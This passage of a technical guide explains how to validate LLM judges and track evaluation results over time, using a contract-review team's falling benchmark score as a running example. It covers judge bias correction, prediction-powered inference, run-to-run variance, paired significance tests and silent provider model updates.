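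Length may also explain part of the lawyers' success in the direct comparisons in *JudgmentBench*, because the better outputs were usually longer. Yang and colleagues reversed the lengths in 300 comparisons and estimated that about 66% of the advantage over chance was associated with length. If that share applied to all the comparisons, the 66.9% success rate would fall to about 56%, close to the rubric's 54.2%. But longer legal work may be better, so this doesn't prove that the lawyers were biased.

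*RubricsTree* (2026) compared scoring health advice on yes-or-no criteria with having a model give an overall score based on general principles. Agreement with a panel of six experts was 0.876 for the criteria and 0.291 for the general principles, on a scale where 1 is perfect. This supports giving model graders detailed criteria, but doesn't show that the criteria beat an expert's overall opinion.

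Better criteria can answer part of the objection. In 39 of its 70 tasks, *GDP.xlsx* pairs a criterion that requires every correct item with one that forbids any others, so an answer that mentions everything fails. The memo rubric could give points for identifying the most serious risk and explaining why it outweighs the rest. Nagl also suggests reserving perhaps a tenth of the points for overall quality and requiring the grader to give a written reason for awarding them.

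Direct comparison shows which of two memos is better but not whether either is fit to send, so it can't replace the rubric in this audit. The lawyers' overall verdicts are still worth recording beside the rubric scores, because when a lawyer rejects a memo that scored well, the rubric may be missing a criterion.

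## Validating a model used as a judge

A judge can misapply even a well-tested rubric or a correct answer key, so the contract team also has to compare the judge's verdicts with lawyers' verdicts on the same outputs.

### Setting up the comparison

The outputs used to validate a judge should come from the pipeline under audit, because a judge that grades one system well may grade another badly. Suppose the contract team runs its system on 300 further contracts from the same logs. Two lawyers grade each output independently, without seeing the judge's verdict, and their disagreements are adjudicated. The team then knows which outputs are correct and how often the lawyers agree.

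The team can use 100 of the outputs to improve the judge's prompt, rewording it as often as it likes. It sets the other 200 aside as the test set until the prompt is final, because a prompt adjusted to match particular verdicts will look better on those outputs than on new ones. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, observes that systems for building judges rarely keep the two sets apart. Before running the test, the team also fixes the judge's model name, temperature, output limit and number of calls per item. If it changes any of these later, it needs to validate the judge again.

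The results should include kappa beside raw agreement, as with the lawyers. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports cases where judges' verdicts mostly matched but chance-corrected agreement was near zero or negative. The two kinds of error also need separate rates, as with a rubric, because passing a wrong notice period is worse than failing a right one.

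Each criterion and each important group, such as amended contracts, needs its own result, because a judge can do well overall and poorly on one of them. *SCICONVBENCH* (2026), a benchmark of conversations about scientific computing, checked two judges on 80 cases balanced across outcomes. On the first of its two headline measures, kappa with human raters was 0.64 for one judge and 0.70 for the other, but on the second it was only 0.47 for both. Agreement was lowest on the measures where the human raters had also disagreed most with each other, and the benchmark uses those measures only as secondary evidence.

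### Judge and experts in ELBench

ELBench, a benchmark of AI models for education, compares its judge with people in this way. Jiang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ELBench*, had three experts independently grade 300 responses, 100 from each of three kinds of open-ended task. Five candidate judges graded the same responses. The measure was quadratic-weighted kappa, in which a disagreement of two levels on the scale counts four times as much as a disagreement of one. Qwen3.6 did best on all three kinds of task:

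| Task | Experts with one another | Qwen3.6 with the experts |
|---|---|---|
| Redirecting harmful requests safely | 0.884 | 0.847 |
| Teaching | 0.862 | 0.836 |
| Producing educational materials | 0.821 | 0.792 |
| Mean | 0.856 | 0.825 |

Jiang and colleagues conclude that the judge tracks the experts about as closely as they track one another. This comparison probably makes the judge look better than it is, because they picked Qwen3.6 for scoring highest on these 300 responses and had no held-out set to check its score. They also compared the judge with the median of the three experts' grades, which varies less than one person's grade, but compared the experts with one another in pairs.

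A judge model can appear worse or better than human raters depending on whether it is compared with one rater or the average of several. On one rubric in *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues, 2026), judges correlated at 0.418 with a single rater and at 0.519 with the mean of three, while single raters correlated at 0.474 with one another. A fair test sets one expert aside, then scores both that expert and the judge against the remaining experts.

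Judges can favour their own outputs, longer answers, and answers in a particular position, according to the research that Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) review in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*. ELBench avoids the first bias because none of the nine models it evaluates is from the Qwen family. Position bias matters little for the contract team, whose judge grades one output at a time. The team should still choose a judge from a different model family than the pipeline's, and check whether the judge's errors favour long answers.

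### Technical faults that look like poor judgement

Someone should read the judge's inputs and outputs before calculating anything. *The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora* (Ballı, 2026) describes a large effect that turned out to be a bug. Language models wrote false answers in Turkish, each was paired with a true answer, and judges had to pick the true one. One judge, GLM-5.2, was right on 64% of the Turkish pairs and 96% of the English pairs. The gap persisted when the sample grew from 50 items to 500, and a controlled experiment seemed to confirm it.

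The cause was a limit of five tokens (words or parts of words) on each output. That was enough for a judge to reply "A" or "B", but the same limit applied to one of the models writing the false answers and cut its answers off after a few words. When Ballı corrected the setting, the gap disappeared. Four robustness checks had missed the fault because they all examined the judges' verdicts, and Ballı found it only by reading the answers.

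Limits can also affect a judge directly. Some models produce long hidden reasoning, which can use up the output limit before they reach a verdict. If the harness drops the last pages of a long contract, the judge may fail a correct answer because it can't find the cited clause. Ballı recommends reading 15 to 20 raw items for each condition, and reporting their lengths and the share that are broken. The contract team should also count missing or unreadable verdicts separately, since recording them as fails would make the pipeline look worse.

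### Correcting a score for the judge's errors

Suppose the judge and the lawyers give these verdicts on the 200 test outputs:

| Lawyers' verdict | Judge passes | Judge fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 171 | 9 | 180 |
| Wrong | 4 | 16 | 20 |

The judge's sensitivity is 171/180, or 0.95, and its specificity is 16/20, or 0.80. It agrees with the lawyers on 93.5% of outputs, and kappa is 0.68.

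On the 400 benchmark contracts, the judge passed 88% of outputs in May. These passes include correct outputs that it rightly passed and wrong ones that it missed. If $\theta$ is the true pass rate, the observed rate $p$ should be

$$p = \theta \times \text{sensitivity} + (1-\theta)(1-\text{specificity})$$

Solving for $\theta$ gives

$$\theta = \frac{p + \text{specificity} - 1}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1} = \frac{0.88 + 0.80 - 1}{0.95 + 0.80 - 1} = \frac{0.68}{0.75} \approx 0.907$$

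or 90.7%. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) recommend this correction in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*. It dates from 1978, when Rogan and Gladen proposed it for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test.

About 363 outputs were correct and 37 were wrong. The judge failed 18 of the correct ones and passed 7 of the wrong ones, which leaves 352 passes. The same judge would overstate the accuracy of a weaker system, passing 65% of outputs if only 60% were correct. Its errors also make any difference in accuracy appear three-quarters of its true size. If its error rates were the same in July, the observed 83% corrects to 84.0%, and the fall since May is 6.7 points rather than the observed five.

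### Finding enough wrong outputs

Specificity is hard to measure because it depends only on wrong outputs, and a good system produces few of them. If lawyers graded all 400 benchmark outputs and found that the judge had caught 30 of the 37 wrong ones, its true specificity could plausibly be from 66% to 90%. With only 20 wrong outputs, as in the test set, the range is 58% to 92%. Putting 58% and 92% into the formula gives true pass rates of 87% and 92%. About 100 wrong outputs would narrow the range for specificity to 71–87%.

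The lawyers therefore need to grade more wrong outputs than a random sample would contain. Lee and colleagues give a rule for dividing a fixed number of human grades between correct and wrong outputs to make the corrected score as precise as possible. With the contract team's figures, about 43 of every 200 graded outputs should be wrong ones, roughly twice the share in a random sample. A team that cares most about missed errors would want an even larger share of wrong outputs.

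Lawyers have to grade outputs to find out which are wrong, and the judge's fails are a good place to look. Suppose they grade all 48 fails and a random 50 of the 352 passes, and find 30 wrong outputs among the fails and one among the passes. Counting these equally puts specificity, the share of wrong outputs that the judge fails, at 30/31, or 97%, which is far too high. Each graded pass represents about seven outputs, so the estimate should be 30/37, or 81%. This estimate still depends heavily on the one wrong output found among the passes, so the team would want to grade more of them.

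Deliberately altered outputs, or outputs from a weaker system, are also a quick source of wrong answers, but the judge may find their errors easier or harder to spot than the pipeline's own. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) tested what happens when a judge's error rates differ between systems. On a set of biology questions, one small model was truly 4.8 points more accurate than another. The judge was much worse at grading the better model, and its raw scores put that model 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with one shared set of error rates widened the false gap to 33 points, with a 95% interval that excluded zero.

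Fiedler recommends reporting sensitivity + specificity − 1 as a warning sign. The correction divides by this number, so a small value greatly magnifies any mistake in the error rates. It is 0.75 for the contract judge. In the biology test, it was 0.09 for the better model and 0.38 for the other.

### Prediction-powered inference

A few human grades give an imprecise estimate, while many judge grades give a biased one, as *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) explains. Prediction-powered inference combines the two by using the human grades to measure the judge's average error. For the contract team, it works like this:

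1. The judge grades the 400 benchmark outputs and passes 88%.
2. The judge and the lawyers both grade the 200 test outputs. The lawyers pass 90% and the judge passes 87.5%, so the judge is 2.5 points too low on average.
3. The team adds the 2.5 points to the judge's score on the benchmark, which gives 90.5%.

The same calculation can start from the lawyers' 90%. The judge passed half a point more of the benchmark outputs than of the test outputs, which suggests that the benchmark outputs are slightly better, so the estimate rises by half a point. A refined version called PPI++ applies only part of that adjustment:

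$$\hat\theta = 0.90 + \lambda\,(0.88 - 0.875)$$

The team chooses $\lambda$ to make the estimate as precise as possible. If the judge is useless, $\lambda$ is near zero and the estimate is the lawyers' pass rate. Here, the best value is about 0.41, which gives an estimate of 90.2%.

The methods differ more in precision than in their estimates:

| Method | Estimated pass rate | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
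| Judge's raw score on 400 outputs | 88.0% | 3.2 points, around a biased value |
| Lawyers' grades on 200 outputs | 90.0% | 4.2 points |
| Correction for sensitivity and specificity | 90.7% | 6.1 points |
| Basic prediction-powered inference | 90.5% | 4.7 points |
| PPI++ | 90.2% | 3.5 points |

Only PPI++ gives a more precise estimate than the lawyers' grades alone. Even if the judge graded thousands more outputs, the PPI++ margin would still be about 3 points, because the number of human grades limits its precision. The sensitivity-and-specificity correction would remain less precise than the lawyers' grades however many outputs the judge graded. Lee and colleagues found the same for all seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, where people vote on which of two answers is better. On AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark for judges, the correction was more precise than human grades alone.

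The older correction is still useful because it stays valid when the pipeline's pass rate changes, provided the judge's sensitivity and specificity don't. Prediction-powered inference requires the human-graded outputs to represent the ones being scored, so the team needs new human grades when the pipeline changes. If the team has oversampled wrong outputs, it must reweight them. It should also decide its sampling plan in advance, since *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) notes that most of these methods assume that earlier results don't influence which items people grade next.

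Judge scores need correction even when the judge agrees closely with people. Arawjo simulated studies that ran significance tests on raw judge scores. For many agreement measures, false positives were most common when agreement between judge and people was "almost perfect". Grading more outputs narrows the confidence interval but doesn't remove the judge's bias, so a small bias can look like a real difference. As a rule of thumb, Arawjo suggests that prediction-powered inference is worthwhile when the squared correlation between judge and human grades is at least 0.4, and that a judge below 0.2 is too poor to use. The contract judge's squared correlation is 0.46. Arawjo's software doesn't apply the correction with fewer than 15 human grades.

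### Twelve essay judges

When a judge awards points rather than a pass or fail, its severity matters. *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, August 2026) measured severity in 12 models from four providers. The study was pre-registered, meaning its hypotheses and main analyses were fixed before data collection, but the dated protocol was kept in the author's own records and publicly archived only afterwards.

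The judges scored 2,377 student essays. Of these, 977 were Portuguese practice essays for ENEM, Brazil's national secondary-school exam, which is scored from 0 to 1,000. The other 1,400 were English essays that two trained raters had each scored. Every judge scored each essay three times, except for one that scored only the Portuguese essays because its provider withdrew access before the English ones. The study cost about \$460 in model calls.

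On the ENEM essays, all 12 judges had similar correlations with the human scores, from 0.47 to 0.56, but their average scores were very different. Llama 3.3 70B averaged 30 points above the human reference, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 189 points below it, a spread of 219 points. Correlation doesn't measure such offsets, so Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Sonnet 4.6 could both correlate at 0.53 with the human scores even though their averages were about 149 points apart.

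Trained people differ far less in severity. On the English essays, the two human raters' average scores differed by at most 1% of the scoring range, while the judges' averages spanned 15% to 33% of it. That compares the extremes of 11 judges with just two people, but a fairer measure of spread was still 8 to 15 times as large for the judges. Rewording the English rubric also changed the judges' ranking by severity considerably, though rewording the Portuguese one hardly changed it.

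Sunkavalli found no evidence that correcting for severity would change which judge agrees best with people, though the test could have missed small effects. Severity matters most when the score itself has consequences, as when it must meet a pass mark.

#### Repetition and calibration

Repeating a judgement made the scores stable but not accurate. Nine judges met the study's consistency standard with a single call, and the other three needed two. Even averaged over three calls, the best judge came closer to a human rater than the second human did on only one of the four English essay sets. Averaging reduces random variation, but it doesn't correct a judge that is consistently too harsh or too lenient.

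Calibrating the judges against human scores helped more, though this part of the study was exploratory and not pre-registered. Sunkavalli used an anchor set of human-scored essays to estimate each judge's average offset, then subtracted that offset from the judge's scores on other essays. The judges' typical error fell from 191 points to 167 with 10 anchor essays, and to 160 with 100. Also adjusting the spread of the scores lowered it to 154. The remaining error came from judges ranking essays differently than people did, which no constant adjustment can fix.

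With a pass mark of 600, 56% of all essays passed on the human score but failed with Amazon's Nova Lite as judge. Calibration cut this to 10%, but another 16% now passed despite failing on the human score, so the judge still gave the wrong result for about a quarter of the essays.

An offset may also vary with quality. On two of the four English sets, judges scored good essays relatively more harshly than weak ones. They showed no such pattern on the third set and the reverse on the fourth. If the contract team's judge is too harsh only on the best memos, adding the same number of points to every score will make the weak memos' scores too high.

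Asking for several sub-scores in one call also produced a halo effect, in which a judge's overall impression can influence every sub-score. Scoring each quality in a separate call roughly halved this effect. It is still unclear whether model judges show more of it than trained people, because a second analysis reversed the study's original result.

#### New versions of the same judge

All five changes of version shifted severity by more than chance could explain:

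| Change of judge | Shift in average score | Change in agreement with people (90% interval for kappa) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 | +0.025 to +0.059 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 | −0.128 to −0.090 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 | −0.021 to −0.001 |
| Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 | +0.122 to +0.172 |
| Llama 3.3 70B to Llama 4 Maverick | −71 | −0.013 to +0.030 |

A school that switched graders from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 would see its scores drop by 133 points even if its students wrote as well as before. Agreement also changed in four of the five cases, although Sunkavalli had predicted that only severity would shift. Re-scoring 20 fixed essays would usually have detected every shift except the 19-point one, which needed about 100 essays.

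The study compared named new versions, so it can't show how often providers update models silently. All the versions were served through one platform, so the study also can't separate a change in the model from a change in how the platform serves it. The ENEM reference is weaker than the English one because the published scores don't identify who gave them. This affects how far each judge appears to be from human standards, but not the differences between judges.

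### Checking criteria in agent runs

When the output is a long record of an agent's work, the judge first has to find the evidence. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tests this with RuVerBench, a set of 2,458 yes-or-no checks of whether an output meets one criterion. The outputs are research reports averaging about 7,000 tokens and records of coding agents averaging about 49,000. Two groups of people independently labelled every check, agreed on 90.4% of them (kappa 0.81), and then resolved the rest.

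The main measure is balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, which a judge can't inflate by passing everything. Of 18 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored highest on research reports (94.7%) and GPT-5.4 scored highest on coding runs (89.4%). People averaged 94.5% and 90.5%, but they were scored against final labels that their own answers had helped to determine. An overall score could hide a weak area. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 88% on checks of an agent's planning but 72% on checks of its tool use.

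Peng and colleagues found that judges made two main kinds of error. They sometimes accepted partial evidence as if it met the whole criterion, and sometimes added requirements that the criterion didn't contain. GPT-5.4 tended to be too strict on coding runs but too lenient on research reports, so a team can't assume that a judge's tendencies carry over to a new task.

How a team runs the judge also matters. In tests on a fifth of the data, Peng and colleagues found that telling judges to require explicit and complete evidence raised one model's score on coding runs by 11.8 points and lowered another's by 9.2. Asking about four or five criteria in one call lowered every tested model's score on those runs, often by more than 10 points, so one criterion per call is safer for long agent runs. Taking a majority vote over repeated calls helped, with most of the gain coming within three to five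 votes.

### When judges agree with one another

Since human grading is expensive, it is tempting to run several judges and trust them when they agree. Mukherjee and colleagues tested this on answers in eight Indian languages, with five judges and three human raters per item. The figures are average correlations between pairs:

| Rubric | Judge with judge | Person with person | Judge with person |
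|---|---|---|---|
| Linguistic acceptability | 0.356 | 0.357 | 0.207 |
| Hallucination | 0.349 | 0.364 | 0.239 |
| Task quality | 0.530 | 0.474 | 0.418 |

On the first two rubrics, judges agreed with one another about as well as people did, but their agreement with people was only 58% and 66% as strong. On task quality, which consists of checkable requirements, their agreement with people was 88% as strong. Averaging more judges moved the result towards the judges' shared opinion but no closer to people's.

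Rao and Callison-Burch found a similar pattern in English when they compared LLM judges with a very different kind of judge, "decision models", which read a rubric and return probabilities without writing any text. On all seven sets with graded scales, the judges agreed more with one another than with the human labels. The judges may still have been right in some of the cases where they differed from the labels, because the labels contain noise and the human raters may have followed conventions that the rubrics left out.

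However, the models often made the same errors. When a decision model called Jev was confidently wrong, LLM judges gave the same wrong answer 96% of the time, compared with about 50% expected if their errors were unrelated. On the sets that Rao and Callison-Burch used, sending Jev's least certain verdicts to one of the cheaper LLM judges gained at most 2.7 points over the best single judge, because the second judge was usually wrong on the same items. A second model is likely to catch more mistakes on RuVerBench's more checkable criteria, where three leading judges shared only 16% to 21% of their errors on average.

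## Recording a baseline and comparing a later run with it

To explain why its score fell from 88% to 83%, the contract team needs to know exactly what it ran in May. By July, the provider may have replaced the model, and the team may not remember which version of the prompt it used. The team therefore has to save these details during the May run.

### What to store

| What to store | Question it helps to answer later |
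|---|---|
| Model name requested, and the version that each response reports | Did the provider point the name at another model? |
| Date, time and region of each request | Did an announced change or an outage fall within the run? Did requests go to different servers? |
| Sampling and reasoning settings, and output limit | Did a setting or a default change? |
| Full text of every prompt | Did someone edit an instruction? |
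| Tool versions, and what each tool returned | Did the model act differently, or did it receive different information? |
| Harness code and environment image | Did the software around the model change? |
| Full transcript of each agent run | At which step did the two runs diverge? |
| Raw outputs, with errors and the reason each one ended | Did the answers get worse, or did more of them go missing? |
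| Versions of the answer key and rubric | Did both runs face the same standard? |
| Judge's reported version, prompt, settings and raw replies | Did the judge grade the same answer differently? |

The model version reported in a response can differ from the one requested. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) left out Gemini 3.5 Flash because Google had withdrawn it and was sending its requests to Gemini 3.6 Flash. A team that stored only the requested name could have reported Gemini 3.6 Flash's results as Gemini 3.5 Flash's.

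An environment image is a packaged copy of the software that a run needs. The team should store the image's digest, a fingerprint computed from its contents. Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) explain in *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* that a tag such as "latest" isn't enough, because someone can later attach it to a different image.

The team should also store each request as it was sent, because the configuration file may not match it. Zhu and Zhang (2026), in *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement*, meant to switch off a model's hidden reasoning, but the requests didn't include the setting. All 100 responses hit the output limit, and none contained a usable answer. Providers' documentation can also be wrong. One model exceeded a documented limit on output length 39-fold.

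The judge needs records as complete as the contract system's because, according to *Prompt-Level Drift as an Operational Monitoring Problem*, even a small edit to a judge's prompt can shift an evaluation's conclusions.

### Grading old outputs or generating new ones

With these records, the team can check a suspected cause by re-scoring or re-generation. Re-scoring means grading the stored outputs again after changing part of the grading, such as the answer key or the judge. Re-generation means running the system on the items again, which the team has to do after changing anything that affects its answers, such as a prompt.

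Re-scoring May's outputs costs less than generating new ones and gives a cleaner comparison, because only the grading differs. It is also the only option once a provider retires the model, since the team can no longer get new outputs from it but can still grade the old ones with any future judge.

*Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (Berriche, Shalby and colleagues, 2026) used both methods to audit eight cybersecurity benchmarks with ten models. On a task that matches software vulnerabilities to their root causes, Gemma-4 gave readable answers to only 2 of 1,000 questions, and both were correct. The benchmark's code ignored unreadable answers and reported a score of 100%. Re-scoring the same outputs out of all 1,000 questions gave 0.2%.

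Other faults had damaged the outputs themselves, so the outputs had to be generated again. One benchmark stopped each model at its first line break, which Qwen3.6 produced while still reasoning. Letting it finish raised its score by 85.9 points. Another benchmark limited answers to five tokens, but the service hosting GPT-5.4 required a limit of at least 16 and rejected every request. The harness then searched the error messages for answer letters, and accidental matches gave GPT-5.4 a score of 0.3%. With a limit of 16 tokens, it scored 81.4%.

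These are extreme cases. The median difference among the eight models affected by the choice of answer-extraction rule was 1.3 points, which would still be about a quarter of the contract team's fall.

### What published results leave out

Moghadasi and Ghaderi began their audit after finding two reported SWE-bench Verified scores about ten points apart for nominally the same model. After an afternoon of reading, they still couldn't tell which one to cite. The two scores came from different harnesses, and the official harness had changed version in the meantime.

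They then scored twelve well-known benchmark papers on how fully each described the benchmark version, harness, model settings, cost and types of failure, giving 0, 0.5 or 1 for each item. The eight papers on agent benchmarks averaged 0.38, and the four on older static benchmarks, which pose single questions, averaged 0.66. None of the eight agent papers gave the cost of running the models or a digest for its environment image.

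Static benchmarks were not scored on the harness, but this doesn't explain the gap, since leaving the harness out of the agent average would lower it slightly, to 0.36. The averages are rough because one person scored every paper in a single pass. They also measure only what the papers disclose, so a careful evaluation could still score badly if its paper reported little.

Berriche and colleagues found similar gaps in eight benchmarks, where documentation alone was not enough to reproduce 44 of the 72 settings. One paper specified random sampling, but its released code effectively always chose the most likely token. Switching between the two methods changed whether one model's answer was correct on 274 of 500 questions.

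*ICML Should Treat Hosted LLM APIs as Versioned Dependencies*, a 2026 position paper, argues that the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) should require papers that rely on hosted models to include a small drift-audit record. This would contain a machine-readable account of what the researchers ran, a script to rerun it, and a few probes for behaviour that should stay constant, such as the format of a tool call or the refusal of a certain request. The probes cost little to run and would catch a broken format. They would probably miss a five-point fall in accuracy on contracts, so an audit team also needs to store its full benchmark run.

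### Why the same request gives different outputs

Even with perfect records, a second run rarely reproduces the first exactly. A model assigns a probability to every token that could come next, and the software usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. At a temperature of zero, the software always picks the most likely token, which in theory makes the output repeatable.

In practice, rounding can make the same model answer the same prompt differently. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) explain in *When LLMs get significantly worse* that computers round as they calculate, so the order of additions can change a sum. For example, if a computer kept only three significant figures, (1,000 − 1,000) + 0.1 would give 0.1, but 1,000 + (−1,000 + 0.1) would give 0, because −999.9 would be rounded to −1,000. Providers process many customers' requests in batches, and the size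 of the batch can change the order of the additions. When two tokens are almost equally likely, a tiny difference can change which one the model picks, and everything it writes afterwards builds on that token.

Zhu and Zhang measured the effect by asking a judge to rank ten candidates at temperature zero, then sending 100 identical requests again the next day. Only 78 rankings were unchanged, although every response listed the same model version. In a follow-up, repeats on the same day matched about as often as repeats on different days (80.5% and 80.0%), so the passage of time didn't explain the changes. On a model that the researchers hosted themselves, heavy traffic raised disagreement from 1.3% to 10.8%.

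Their task was unusually sensitive, because many candidates were almost tied and a single swap counted as a changed ranking. The judge's top choice stayed the same 95 times out of 100. A judge that gives one pass-or-fail verdict per contract should be steadier.

Small differences between runs have more time to grow when the system is an agent. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran coding agents ten times in each of twelve set-ups on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. Within a set-up, the best and worst runs were 2.2 to 6.0 points apart. Runs often diverged within the first few percent of their tokens. Setting the temperature to zero didn't reduce the variation, and it cut one agent's average score from 31.4% to 20.4%. A team that changes the temperature just to get steadier scores may test a worse system than the one its staff use.

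### How many runs to make

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) puts the problem in five words: "One run is one draw." To find out how much its own results vary, the contract team should run the benchmark twice in May, ideally on different days. Suppose 15 contracts go from pass to fail between those two runs and 16 go from fail to pass. If $f$ is the share of items whose verdict changes and $n$ is the number of items, the standard deviation of the score from run to run is about

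$$\sigma = \sqrt{\frac{f}{2n}} = \sqrt{\frac{31/400}{800}} \approx 0.0098$$

or 1 percentage point. This includes variation in the judge, which the team can measure separately by having it grade the same stored outputs twice.

The number of runs then depends on the smallest change that would matter. To have an 80% chance of detecting a change of $\delta$ points at the usual 5% significance level, the team needs about

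$$\frac{2(1.96+0.84)^2\sigma^2}{\delta^2} \approx \frac{15.7\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

runs before the change and the same number after it. With $\sigma$ at 1 point, a single run each time is enough to detect a five-point change. A two-point change takes four runs each time, and a one-point change takes 16. With a standard deviation of 1.5 points, which Bjarnason and colleagues measured for some of their coding agents, the formula gives 9 runs for two points and 36 for one.

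Extra runs don't make up for a small benchmark. As *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) explains, results vary both between items and between runs on the same item, and repeats reduce only the variation between runs. Five runs would narrow the contract team's margin for contracts in general only from 3.2 points to 2.7, because they would all use the same 400 contracts. The margin for a change between May and July on those contracts would shrink much more, from 2.7 points to 1.2. The team should average each contract's results before analysing them, so that it has 400 observations rather than 2,000.

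### Consistency as a result in itself

An average also does not show how often a system gets the same task right every time. Kelly and colleagues built Humanity's First Exam to measure this. It has 544 simple questions, arranged in 136 groups of four closely related versions. One question asks how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. Eighteen models answered every question six times.

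The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. When all four tries at a question had to be correct, their scores fell slightly, to between 94% and 97.5%. When all four tries had to be correct on all four versions of the question, 16 answers in total, they averaged 85.8%.

GPT-6.2 Astra failed the same few questions almost every time. It is right 97.8% of the time on a single try, so if its errors were purely random, it would get 16 answers in a row right only about 70% of the time. It actually did so 92.4% of the time. Repeating the original question would therefore have revealed little about its weaknesses on the other versions, so the contract team should run its altered copies of contracts as well as repeating the originals.

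The builders kept only questions that at least one earlier model got wrong, so the drop may be smaller in everyday work. The reasoning setting also affected some models' scores. At low effort, Gemini 4 Carbon's score on the 16-answer measure fell from 80.5% to 63.1%, while Gemini 4 Neon's hardly changed.

### Comparing May with July

If the May and July scores came from two separate samples of 400 contracts, the standard error of the difference would be

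$$\sqrt{\frac{0.88 \times 0.12}{400} + \frac{0.83 \times 0.17}{400}} \approx 0.025$$

or 2.5 points. The five-point fall is about two standard errors, which chance would produce about 4% of the time if nothing had changed. But both runs used the same contracts, so the team can compare them one by one:

| | Pass in July | Fail in July | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass in May | 316 | 36 | 352 |
| Fail in May | 16 | 32 | 48 |
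| Total | 332 | 68 | 400 |

The 348 contracts with the same verdict in both months provide no evidence of a change in either direction. Of the other 52, 36 went from pass to fail and 16 from fail to pass. If nothing had changed, each of the 52 would have been as likely to go one way as the other, like a coin toss. McNemar's test, from 1947, measures how far the split is from even. With $b$ contracts going from pass to fail and $c$ from fail to pass, the statistic is

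$$\frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c} = \frac{(36-16)^2}{36+16} = \frac{400}{52} \approx 7.7$$

A value at least this large would occur by chance about 0.6% of the time (p ≈ 0.006), or 0.8% by an exact calculation from the coin-toss probabilities. The 95% interval for the fall is about 1.5 to 8.5 points.

Pairing matters more in practice when the fall is smaller. If 32 contracts had got worse and 16 better, a four-point fall, the paired test would give p ≈ 0.02, while treating the runs as separate samples would give about 0.10. Kübler and colleagues used a one-sided version of the test, which looks only for a decline, to show that compressing part of a model's calculations had really made it worse, although its accuracy fell by only 0.79 points across several benchmarks. The contract team should use the two-sided version, because an unexpected improvement would also mean May's score is out of date.

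The same five-point fall would be weak evidence if more verdicts had changed between the runs. If verdicts got worse on 110 contracts and better on 90, the statistic would be 2.0 and p about 0.16. The team has to store the verdict on every contract because the two scores alone don't show how many verdicts changed.

Like the standard-error formula, the test assumes that items are independent. If the system's search tool had failed for an hour in July and spoiled 20 contracts, that one failure would count as 20 separate pieces of evidence. The team should check the error logs, then repeat the July run on another day. If it tests every week, it should expect some false alarms.

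McNemar's test shows that something changed, but it can't identify the cause. The statistic would be 7.7 whether the provider updated the contract system's model or the judge, or someone edited the harness.

Many of the 36 new failures may be due to chance. The two May runs differed by 15 or 16 contracts in each direction even though nothing had changed between them, so only about 20 of the 36 are more than ordinary variation would produce. If the team reruns only the 36, some will pass by chance and the system will seem to have partly recovered. The team should rerun all 400 contracts, so that chance failures among the others can offset those passes.

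## What a provider can change behind the same model name

The contract team can be fairly sure that its results changed between May and July. If its records show the same prompts, settings and tools in both months, the team has reason to suspect a change by the provider of the contract system's model or the provider of the judge. A provider can change a great deal without changing the model name that a customer's code requests.

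Abraham and Bucknall (2026), in *Silent Updates*, sort these changes into layers. Model-layer changes alter the weights, through further training or compression. System-layer changes alter what surrounds the weights, such as the system prompt (the standing instructions placed before a user's request), the safety classifiers and the routing. Surface-layer changes make two products with the same model name behave differently, such as a chatbot and the API, the interface that developers' code calls. Each kind of change leaves different traces:

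| Change | What a customer may notice |
|---|---|
| Alias moved to a newer version | A changelog entry, and often a new version in the response |
| Snapshot redirected to another model | A response that reports a different version from the one requested |
| Weights retrained under the same name | A different tone or different judgements, often with no change in the reported version |
| Weights compressed, or new serving software | Slightly worse or occasionally garbled outputs, often with no other sign |
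| New system prompt or default reasoning effort | Longer or shorter answers, with different response times and token counts |
| Changed memory handling | Forgetfulness and repetition in long or resumed sessions |
| Some requests routed to another model or server | Good and bad answers side by side, varying by time, region or user |
| Withdrawal | Error messages, or a redirect |

### Moved aliases and redirected snapshots

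A provider can frequently change the model behind an alias. Abraham and Bucknall found that DeepSeek kept the name `deepseek-chat` through ten documented releases in nineteen months. A result labelled only `deepseek-chat` could therefore describe any of several models, although DeepSeek's changelog lists the release dates.

A provider can redirect a dated model name to a newer model, even though developers expect a dated snapshot to stay the same. Google released `gemini-2.5-pro-preview-03-25` in April 2025, then redirected that name to a newer version, 05-06, when it released the latter on 6 May. Google disclosed the redirect only that day. It wrote in its changelog that the older name would "automatically point to the new version". The launch post, Kilpatrick's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview* (2025), mentioned the redirect near the end and told developers that "no action is required".

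Many developers found out about the change from their own systems. In *Urgent Feedback & Call for Correction*, a thread on Google's developer forum, one developer posted the data returned with a response. The code had requested 03-25, but the data listed the model as 05-06. The prompt took 8,920 of the 17,112 tokens used, and the model used the other 8,192, which was exactly the output limit. The developer suspected that the new model's hidden reasoning had used up that limit. Another developer's requests had slowed from 20 seconds to over five minutes. Timeouts and cut-off answers can easily be mistaken for faults in a developer's own code, and a third developer had spent hours looking for one there.

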